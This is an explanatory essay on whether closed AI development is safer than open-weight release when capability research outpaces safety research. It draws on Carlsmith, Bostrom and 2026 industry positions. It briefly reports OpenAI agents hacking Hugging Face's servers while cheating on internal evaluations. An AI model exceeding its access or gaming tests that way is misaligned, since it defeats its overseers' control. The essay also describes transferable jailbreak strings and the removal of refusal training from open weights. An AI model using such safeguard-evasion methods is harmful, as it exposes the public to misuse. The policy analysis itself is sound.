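# Whether closed AI development is safer than open release when capability research outpaces safety research

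## Open and closed AI development, and the gap between capability and safety research

A company that has trained an advanced AI model has to decide who gets it. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it, or put it on the internet for anyone to copy, run and alter. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree on which is safer. Their disagreement rests on another one, about how fast different kinds of research are advancing. Many researchers believe that their field is learning to make AI systems more powerful faster than it is learning to keep them safe. If they are right, choosing between open and closed development may do less to solve the safety problem than either side expects.

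### What a release makes available

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units, loosely modelled on neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. In training, a developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a file of numbers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison.

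A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Claude Opus 5.5, from the US company Anthropic, is a current example. People use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and Anthropic can monitor that traffic and cut it off. Closed models differ in how much access outsiders get. Some developers have described a model without letting anyone outside use it, while others let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples.

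An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a current example. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active each time it runs (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot kept the model closed for twelve days, offering it only through its own service from 23 October 2026, and then published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot cannot undo the release, because copies on private machines remain even if hosting sites take down the files. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model also has no way to make everyone install the correction.

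A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code. In September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with the data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, this lets researchers retrace how the models were developed and reproduce the results. *Olmo 3*, from the American research institute Ai2 in November 2025, similarly promises traceability back to the training data.

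Much of the press uses "open source" for AI models that are only open-weight. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, explains that the term primarily means open weights in AI. The difference affects what users and researchers can do. Kimi's licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a firm selling the model as a service and billing more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that very large products must display the model's name. Without the training data, outsiders who want to know why a model behaves as it does have to work backwards from the weights.

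### Publishing weights and publishing research

Research openness, meaning whether a developer publishes its methods, code and findings, is separate from whether it publishes weights. CNA reports that some Chinese developers make models available for download but give little insight into how they built them. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private but uses its Alignment Science Blog to publish research on whether AI systems do what their makers intend. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot published the full weights, a technical report and details of the training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026).

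A developer can also publish its safety research while withholding its capability research, which is roughly what someone worried about the balance between the two would want. CNA counts Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that do not disclose the data and techniques behind their models. Releasing a model's weights does not allow the same separation, because anyone who downloads the model to study its failures also gets all of its capabilities.

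A developer can weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, though the reduction in capability was fairly modest. According to Moonshot figures reported by Metro Libre, the published version solves 81% of the problems on one hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version.

### Capability research, safety research and the gap between them

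Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. The classic method is to train larger networks on more data. A more recent one is to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which Bengio and colleagues credit with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Other work changes the network's design. Moonshot AI redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a network that picks out which pieces of the input matter, so that very long texts take less computing power to process. Researchers can also improve a finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power could in principle have attempted the same.

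Safety research is work on making AI systems that behave as intended, resist misuse and can be checked. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the aim as "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Its examples include tests that still work when a model can tell a test from real use, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that retraining does not easily restore it. Others are ways to monitor and interrupt AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps with little human supervision.

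Some research advances both capability and safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model with rewards for the kinds of answers they preferred and penalties for the kinds they did not. After its initial training, a model is good at continuing text but rather poor at helping people. Training on human preferences makes it follow instructions better and refuse at least some harmful requests, which both safety researchers and sales teams want. Having a model write out its reasoning also serves both purposes, because it improves performance and gives a monitor something to check for signs of a harmful plan. Anyone comparing the amounts of capability and safety research therefore has to decide how to classify such work, and that choice affects the result.

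Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, gave the comparison a simple form in March 2025, in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He puts the power of AI systems on a single scale and marks two points on it for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. For the field as a whole, the frontier is the level of the strongest existing systems, and the safety range reaches up to the highest level that existing safety methods can handle. The research gap is the shortfall of safety research against what the current level of capability requires. With F for the frontier and S for the top of the safety range:

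gap = F − S, whenever F is greater than S

The formula distinguishes the size of the gap from the speed at which it changes. Suppose, in invented units, that S starts at 10 and F at 8, and that F rises by 3 a year and S by 1. Capability research outpaces safety research from the start, but there is no gap for the first year. After three years F is at 17, S is at 13 and the gap is 4. If safety research then speeds up to match capability research, the gap stays at 4. To close it, safety research has to move faster than capability research, or somebody has to slow the frontier down. Carlsmith calls these two remedies safety progress and capability restraint, and adds a third factor, risk evaluation, which is the ability to tell where the safe region ends.

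The model is a toy, as Carlsmith says himself. Capability is not one number, safety comes in degrees, and a person who thinks AI development safe by default might draw no upper limit at all. Carlsmith also had loss of control chiefly in mind, though he thinks the model extends to other risks that grow with capability. (He now works at Anthropic, as he discloses in a later essay, where he adds that he speaks only for himself.)

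The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) holds that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. People who draw up an agenda for safety research are likely to want more of it, but the contributors to this one include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, who have less reason to exaggerate the shortfall.

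### Misuse and loss of control

The decision whether to release an AI system openly affects the risks of misuse and loss of control differently. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud, a computer break-in or, in the extreme case, a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

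People use a closed model through an account, and the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and ban users. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned their accounts. CBS News points out in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could discover this partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. Of the developer's safeguards, only the refusal training remains in downloaded weights, and a user with some skill can remove it with further training. In Carlsmith's terms, publishing the weights gives everyone the developer's frontier but only part of its safety range.

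Closed development is only a partial barrier to misuse. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers still get past the safeguards on leading models at a high rate, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model without any of the monitoring. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

Developers can lose control of a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. They use models inside the company, a practice called internal deployment, sometimes well before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. A system that goes wrong in that role is already on the company's computers, whether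 or not the public can download it. OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models private, but in 2026 its agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

Publishing a model's weights creates more places where the system might escape its operators' control, but it also lets researchers outside the company look for the fault that would cause this. Keeping the weights private does not prevent a loss of control that starts inside the company.

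### Who releases what in late 2026

Chinese developers now tend to release their models openly and American developers tend to keep theirs closed, though there are many American exceptions. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot publish capable models every few months, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* observes. People's Daily cites an official Chinese count of more than 10 billion downloads. One user can download many times, so the figure is better evidence of wide circulation than of how many people use the models. Rakuten AI 3.0 is an independent sign of that circulation. It launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from the Japanese government, and people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

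The strongest American models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic offer theirs only through their own services, as News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes, and Google largely does the same. Meta's Llama was the major American exception until April 2026, when Meta turned to Muse Spark, which City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) describes as its first fully closed model. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still offer open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Nvidia, Arcee AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab also publish weights, but Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* found that Chinese open models continued to outperform American ones.

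Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones vary by source. Moonshot AI reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the October launch, News.at cautioned that these figures had not been independently verified. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

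### The question and four answers

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that open models broaden defence and help people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make them harder to develop, CBS News reports.

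People disagree about whether closed AI development is safer than open release when capability research outpaces safety research. Those who favour closed development think it is, because a developer that holds the weights can guard them, monitor how people use the models and gain time for safety research to catch up. Those who favour open release argue that outside researchers and defenders need the models themselves, and that secrecy leaves a few companies to check their own work. A third group thinks the choice is secondary because, once the most advanced models are beyond what safety research covers, both approaches lead to systems that nobody knows how to handle, though perhaps at different times. Others reject a general rule and would decide model by model, based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools.

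## The case that closed development is safer

There are two separate arguments for keeping advanced models closed. The first is that a developer that keeps the weights can monitor how people use a model, fix it, restrict access to it and withdraw it. The second is that a developer with a lead over its competitors can pause to finish its safety work before anyone overtakes it. The two arguments often appear together, but they rest on different assumptions, because monitoring is useful even without a lead and a lead is useful even if nobody tries to misuse the model.

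### Keeping control of access

OpenAI came to the access argument through its own releases. In 2019, it did not know whether people would use its new text generator, GPT-2, to write phishing emails, so it published a small version first. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. The next model, GPT-3, was much more capable, and in 2020 OpenAI offered it only through an API. One reason, OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, was that access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The policy later proved useful when OpenAI, working with Microsoft, found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

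*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the safeguards a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Filters are the easiest to remove. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could disable its filter by deleting one line of code. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the examples customers supply, but nobody inspects what people do to a downloaded copy, so they can restore abilities the developer removed or add new ones. Users of a downloaded copy can also skip later corrections, and those exploiting a flaw have the most reason to do so.

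Publishing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used the weights of two open models to automatically generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In 2026, closed developers have used their control over their models to restrict access and, once, under government order, to withdraw it. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a handful of technology companies, and OpenAI gave vetted security professionals limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models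 and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The models were back online by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Whether or not the order was wise, Anthropic could suspend access and later restore it, whereas no such order could have reached copies of published weights.

The contrast is clearest between models of similar ability. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, on building working attacks against part of a web browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused fewer requests and still did most ordinary tasks. Anthropic was testing a competitor's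 product, so these results would be more convincing if somebody else repeated them. But Z.ai had also been worried, and held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Nobody can undo an open release. If a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, it makes sense to wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because waiting only postpones the benefits.

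### Time to finish the safety work

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument about time in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. This is closer to research openness than to publishing weights, but publishing weights has a similar effect because a competitor can download a trained system instead of paying to make one. Bostrom was thinking mainly of the final period before superintelligent AI, and of what he calls the control problem, the problem of designing such a system to do what its designers intend.

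He begins with the differences between developers. Some have better algorithms or code, and some have more computing power or data. If they all share their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. The leader then loses two options.

Closed development can preserve a lead long enough for a developer to pause for safety work. Some of that work may be possible only when the system is nearly finished, because the solution depends on the system's details. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six more months to design, install and test after everything else works. Suppose, using invented leads, that the nearest competitor is nine months behind and does not intend to work on control. The leader can do the safety work and still finish three months ahead. If openness has cut the lead to two months, the competitor will finish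 four months before the leader's safety work is done, so the leader must either skip that work or let a careless competitor finish first.

A crowded field makes this worse, because it takes only one competitor to go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom makes the point in words, but a simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows. If each of n competitors has the same independent chance p of going ahead, then

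chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, the chance is 19% for two competitors and 88% for twenty. Real companies influence one another, so the exact figures mean little. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

The leader also loses the option of accepting a safety measure that makes the system worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A pause delays the leader by a fixed number of months, but a slower system is a handicap for as long as it runs, and in a close race the leader could lose its lead. A developer far enough ahead could accept the handicap for a while, until researchers found a safety method that didn't make the system worse. If no such method existed, the developer could use the time to seek a worldwide agreement not to launch the faster, more dangerous kind.

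This argument doesn't depend on openness making AI as a whole advance much faster. Bostrom thought openness might do so and leave safety behind, because safety researchers already publish most of their work and have less to gain from further openness. But he expected the effect on overall speed to be modest and gave it little weight. His main argument about the research gap concerns whether anyone at the frontier can stop without being overtaken, more than how fast the frontier advances.

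Alexander (2015) had already made a blunter version of the argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, shortly after OpenAI's founders announced that they would make their work freely available. He argues that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test her AI until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving her an advantage. But if she then puts her results on the internet, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the system on while she is still testing.

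Alexander said he was assuming a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human intelligence to far above it very quickly, and that such systems would be very difficult to control. He thought that if AI instead improved slowly and stayed manageable, there would be many roughly equal systems, the main worry would be who controlled them, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. So far the world looks more like this slower scenario, with several developers releasing systems of similar strength every few months, though this does not rule out a sudden jump later. Bostrom's argument about pausing holds even without a sudden jump, as long as the safety work takes longer than the leader's head start over its rivals.

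In response to the worry about careless or malicious users, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman said he expected that many AI systems, used by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor. Bostrom doubted that numbers alone would help. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share a fault and fail together, and having many systems doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. But he granted that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

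He also did not think developers should always have been secretive. Anything published long before the critical stage will probably have spread by then, so early openness may do little harm. A project could start open and close later, although its openness could not then serve as a binding promise to share. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not give away too much else. On his argument, developers should share safety methods but keep the strongest systems and the means of building them private.

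### How much its supporters would restrict

Supporters of closed development usually want to restrict only some models. Seger and colleagues, most of them at universities and policy institutes, wrote that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits to most software and AI development. They listed outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over the technology among its advantages. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, such as help with new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. But they concluded that some of the models they expected in the near future should not be open-sourced, at least at first.

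Seger and colleagues based their case mainly on a difference between AI models and ordinary software. Opening a program's source code usually helps people who fix flaws more than people who exploit them. Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable. Finding out why a model misbehaves takes a lot of time and money, the remedy is often unclear, and a fault in one widely used model carries over into everything people have built on it.

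Seger and colleagues also thought that developers could provide many of the benefits of open release in other ways. A developer can release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get, and involve the public in decisions about the technology. They admitted that these substitutes have shortcomings. They wanted developers to assess a model's risks before publishing it, including what it could do after somebody fine-tuned it for harm, and they wanted governments to step in where the stakes were high enough. They acknowledged that a model too dangerous to publish now might become safe to publish later, once society was better prepared for it.

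In July 2026 Dario Amodei set out a similar position in a post on Anthropic's website. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The greater of his two fears was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger would not depend on whether the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret.

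His second fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and models with serious alignment problems, meaning they do not behave as intended. He thought open weights could be riskier here, for the reasons in the access argument. But he wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

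Instead he asked for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wanted the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous. He guessed that in biology, a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

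Amodei's position is much weaker than a general claim that closed development is safer. His three measures include a test but no rule for a model that fails it, and that rule would determine how much his policy restricted open release. Others at Anthropic have been less cautious. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reported that Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Princen assumes an answer to the question that Amodei wanted to leave to testing.

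### What has to be true

Both arguments assume the weights stay secret. Seger and colleagues expected frequent leaks, because the weights fit in a file that is easy to copy and share. Their example was LLaMA, which was on the public internet a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023. A company that gives its weights to nobody is less exposed to leaks, but it can still be exposed through its partners and suppliers. In 2026, according to The Week, Anthropic investigated how a group of users had got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. They could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

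Keeping weights secret is not enough to support the argument about time, because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs and competitors can learn from a closed model through distillation. Amodei himself wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

The lead also has to be long enough. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats open models' lag behind closed ones as a chance for defenders to act before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but they are too short for Bostrom's six months of control work. His argument also depends on the developer's lead over its nearest competitor, open or closed. If two closed companies are level, keeping their weights private gives neither of them time to stop.

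The access argument depends on closed models having a lead over open ones, because monitoring and bans prevent much less harm when a comparable model is free to download. Anthropic can ban a hacker from Claude, but if an open model is nearly as good, the hacker can switch to it and lose only some convenience and perhaps some quality.

A lead makes closed development safer only if the company uses it for safety work. The company could just as easily use the time to train its next model or win customers. Bostrom warned, in a note on a related point, that most groups probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are. A developer's confidence in its own altruism and concern for safety is therefore poor evidence of either.

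The argument also assumes that finishing first with a safe system makes later systems less dangerous, a premise that supporters of closed development tend to discuss less. If a careless competitor still switches on its unsafe system six months later, the leader has only delayed the harm. To prevent that harm, the leader would have to do more than sell its safe system. Bostrom suggested that it might use its position to bring about global coordination. More modestly, it could use its system to strengthen defences, or publish its safety methods so that competitors no longer had to choose between speed and safety.

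### The commercial interest of closed developers

Companies that sell access to closed models would profit from restrictions on open ones. The bank Revolut, for example, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial considerations strongly influence them as cheaper competitors catch up. "They don't have huge moats," he said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI openly gave income as a reason, alongside safety, for putting GPT-3 behind an API.

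The objection is a good reason to distrust a company's word, but it does not refute the arguments, which were first made by people with no model to sell. Alexander was criticising OpenAI's plan to be open, and Bostrom was an academic writing when the leading companies still published much of their research. The companies' positions also don't follow neatly from their business models. Google and OpenAI, which also depend on closed models, signed the July letter defending open weights and left Anthropic on its own, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Signing was a small commitment, since the letter did not oblige them to publish their own best models. Other signatories had interests too, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

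Amodei pointed out that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and he declined to ask for one. That counts somewhat in his favour, but he did ask for chip controls and action on distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

The conflict of interest matters most where outsiders have to rely on the company's account. Anyone can check Bostrom's reasoning about a six-month pause without knowing who gains from it. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a particular company monitors its users well or uses its lead for safety work, and the company has a financial reason to give a flattering answer. People who accept the case for closed development therefore have good reason to want independent inspectors inside the companies that benefit from it.

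## The case that open release is safer

Supporters of open release would rather publish the weights and let anyone examine them than rely on inspectors inside the companies. They argue that publication helps safety research more than capability research, and that people defending computer systems need models as strong as the ones attackers use. They also argue that closed development concentrates power in a few companies and hides their failures.

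The best-known joint statement by supporters of open release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Mozilla. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 signatories by 2 August. Most of the letter concerns cost, competition and American leadership. On safety, the signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified copies that are hard to trace. But they write that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can find and fix faults in open ones. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

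### Outside researchers

One argument for open release is that open weights help safety research more than capability research. Much safety research examines finished models to find hidden dangerous abilities, work out how the network arrives at its answers, or test whether further training brings back knowledge that the developer removed. Customers of a closed model can usually only send it text and read the reply. Researchers with the weights can record the activity inside the network, alter part of it and see what changes, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. Capability research is largely about training better models, which requires training methods, data and a lot of computing power, and an open-weight release need not include any of these. Safety research is also the smaller field, so it may have more easy discoveries left.

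Publishing more of a model helps safety researchers, but it also helps everyone else. Developers can build on finished weights to get more capability. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3. Some safety questions concern the training itself, such as when a model first learned to behave differently during tests. To answer them, researchers need the data and checkpoints that come with fully open-source models such as Olmo 3. Competitors can use the same material to learn how to train a similar model.

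Bostrom noted that keeping an AI system secret prevents outsiders from improving either its safety or its capability. He argued that safety might still gain more from letting them in, partly because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. They can see when a model writes broken code, but a hidden fault may not show for months. If developers lean towards optimism, it will distort their beliefs about safety more, and outsiders can correct it. Bostrom compared this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, in which epidemiologists from a neighbouring field debated with the flu researchers closest to the work whether it was wise.

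His other reason is that safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it, so a company has less incentive to fund safety than abilities it can sell. Outside researchers and their funders have less to gain from sales, so they may put a larger share of their effort into safety.

Bostrom had doubts about both reasons. Outsiders can have selfish motives too, since capability work may be more fun or a better way to impress an employer. If a developer cares about safety more than most people do, outsiders would dilute its efforts. He also argued that safety researchers already publish most of their work, so further openness may speed up capability research more than safety research. He added in a note that safety work may be harder to divide among scattered researchers, in which case a larger group would help it less.

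Even if safety research gains more in percentage terms, the research gap can go on growing. Suppose again that the frontier rises by 3 invented units a year and the safety range by 1, so that the gap grows by 2. If open release speeds up capability research by 20% and safety research by 50%, the frontier rises by 3.6 and the safety range by 1.5. The gap now grows by 2.1 a year, slightly faster than before. In general, if f and s are the yearly rises in the frontier and the safety range, and a and b are the proportional speed-ups, openness slows the growth of the gap only when

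b × s > a × f

With these figures, the percentage gain in safety research must be more than three times the gain in capability research. The slower safety research is relative to capability research, the harder this condition is to meet. This weakens the argument in the situation it is meant for, where capability research is well ahead, but does not refute it, because nobody knows a and b in advance.

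A closed developer can also let outsiders contribute to safety work, as Bostrom recommended, by giving selected researchers deep access to a model. But the developer then chooses its own critics. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a publicly and charitably funded research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier, so that the best researchers don't have to join a company to study the strongest systems, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

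### Models for defenders

Defenders often have to attack a computer system to find out whether it is secure. Their requests for help look much like a criminal's, and a closed model may refuse both. Defenders can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, adapt it to the system they are testing, and keep confidential records on their own machines.

Nvidia made this the basis of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it launched three days after the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites Hugging Face, which used an open model during the July attack after closed ones blocked its analysis. The company also argues that many separately controlled defences have no single point of failure. It accepts that people can misuse open models and wants developers to combine openness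 with strong safeguards and quick repairs, but these are not easy to enforce on a downloaded copy.

Instead of releasing a model openly, closed developers can offer vetted access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. This can be better for the chosen defenders, because they get the model before attackers have anything similar, whereas an open release reaches defenders and attackers on the same day. But a small hospital is unlikely to be among the first a company vets, and access can end suddenly. When the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign users in June, the order covered defenders abroad as well as attackers. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the computer scientist and novelist Naam (2026) argues that broad access is the best way to let people secure their own sites.

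How much equal access helps depends on whether attacking or defending is easier. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, but that this also lets people fix them. That helps if someone fixes a vulnerability before an attacker exploits it. Biology may be an exception, as Dario Amodei argued in his reply on Anthropic's website.

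Bostrom had described the general problem using a hypothetical microorganism that could devastate the natural environment and would be cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent actors could make it, one would probably release it sooner or later, by accident, in a war or as part of a blackmail attempt. Each additional actor with the technology makes this more likely, and giving defenders the same technology does not help. The argument that open release helps defenders is therefore much stronger for software, where a team can sometimes find and repair a flaw within days. The letter's signatories apply this argument only to cybersecurity, but use it to defend open weights in general.

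### Concentrated power and hidden failures

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy that allowed Anthropic to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming it had the right to make this decision. A developer could not degrade answers this way if the model ran on somebody else's computer.

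Anyone with the weights can also test a model for as long as they like and publish the results without the developer's permission. But weights reveal little about what happens inside the company. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on internal evaluations, and outsiders could have studied every model OpenAI had published without learning of the hack. Inspections and a duty to report incidents would do more to expose such failures, and governments could require both without making anyone publish weights.

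Openness is more likely than closed development to spread power, as Bostrom granted. He also thought that promises to share the benefits of AI could improve safety, because developers who expect to benefit even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

But he also described a way in which openness could help a small group take control. Suppose that building an advanced AI requires k key ideas, and that a researcher comes upon each of them at an average rate of r a year. A lone researcher working for y years has any given idea with probability p, and n researchers working together have it with probability q:

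p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The lone researcher's chance of having all k ideas is pᵏ, and the group's is qᵏ. With invented values of r = 0.1, y = 5 and n = 10, p is 39% and q is 99%. If the project needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher's chance is about 1% and the group's is 97%. If openness has made four of the ideas public, the lone researcher's chance rises to 39%, and a few people who answer to nobody could supply the last step.

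A small group in a garage could develop a leading model only if computing power were already plentiful and ideas were the bottleneck. The current cost of developing one makes this look less likely than it did in theory. If chips are the bottleneck, Bostrom expected openness to shift influence towards whoever already has wealth and computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Open weights let people in other countries use and adapt AI, but most of those countries still can't train a leading model.

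Even when weights are published, companies can concentrate power in other ways. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points to the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. With different harnesses, the same open model can run a nurses' advice line or a telephone scam. Krikorian, who is chief technology officer of Mozilla, worries that the big companies will lock customers into their harnesses even as the models become interchangeable. Competition between several closed companies can also prevent a monopoly. Naam says that this is already much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open weights are a further improvement.

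### Many AIs checking one another

Sam Altman's hope that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor still has supporters. Naam would like developers to check their AIs with one another's. Another company's model might detect problems that a developer's own model missed, and a system that went wrong would face others of similar strength.

Bostrom's objection that systems built on the same published code may share a fault also applies here. A fault in DeepSeek V3 could reappear in the Japanese model built on it, in which case neither model would be a reliable check on the other. Openness may produce more developers but make their systems more alike, so Bostrom could not say whether it would increase diversity. Secrecy doesn't guarantee diversity either, since the strings of characters that Seger and colleagues described worked on both open and closed models.

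A balance between AI systems does not necessarily protect people either. Bostrom observed that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Systems can also fail through their interactions, as simple trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. More advanced systems might also coordinate with each other.

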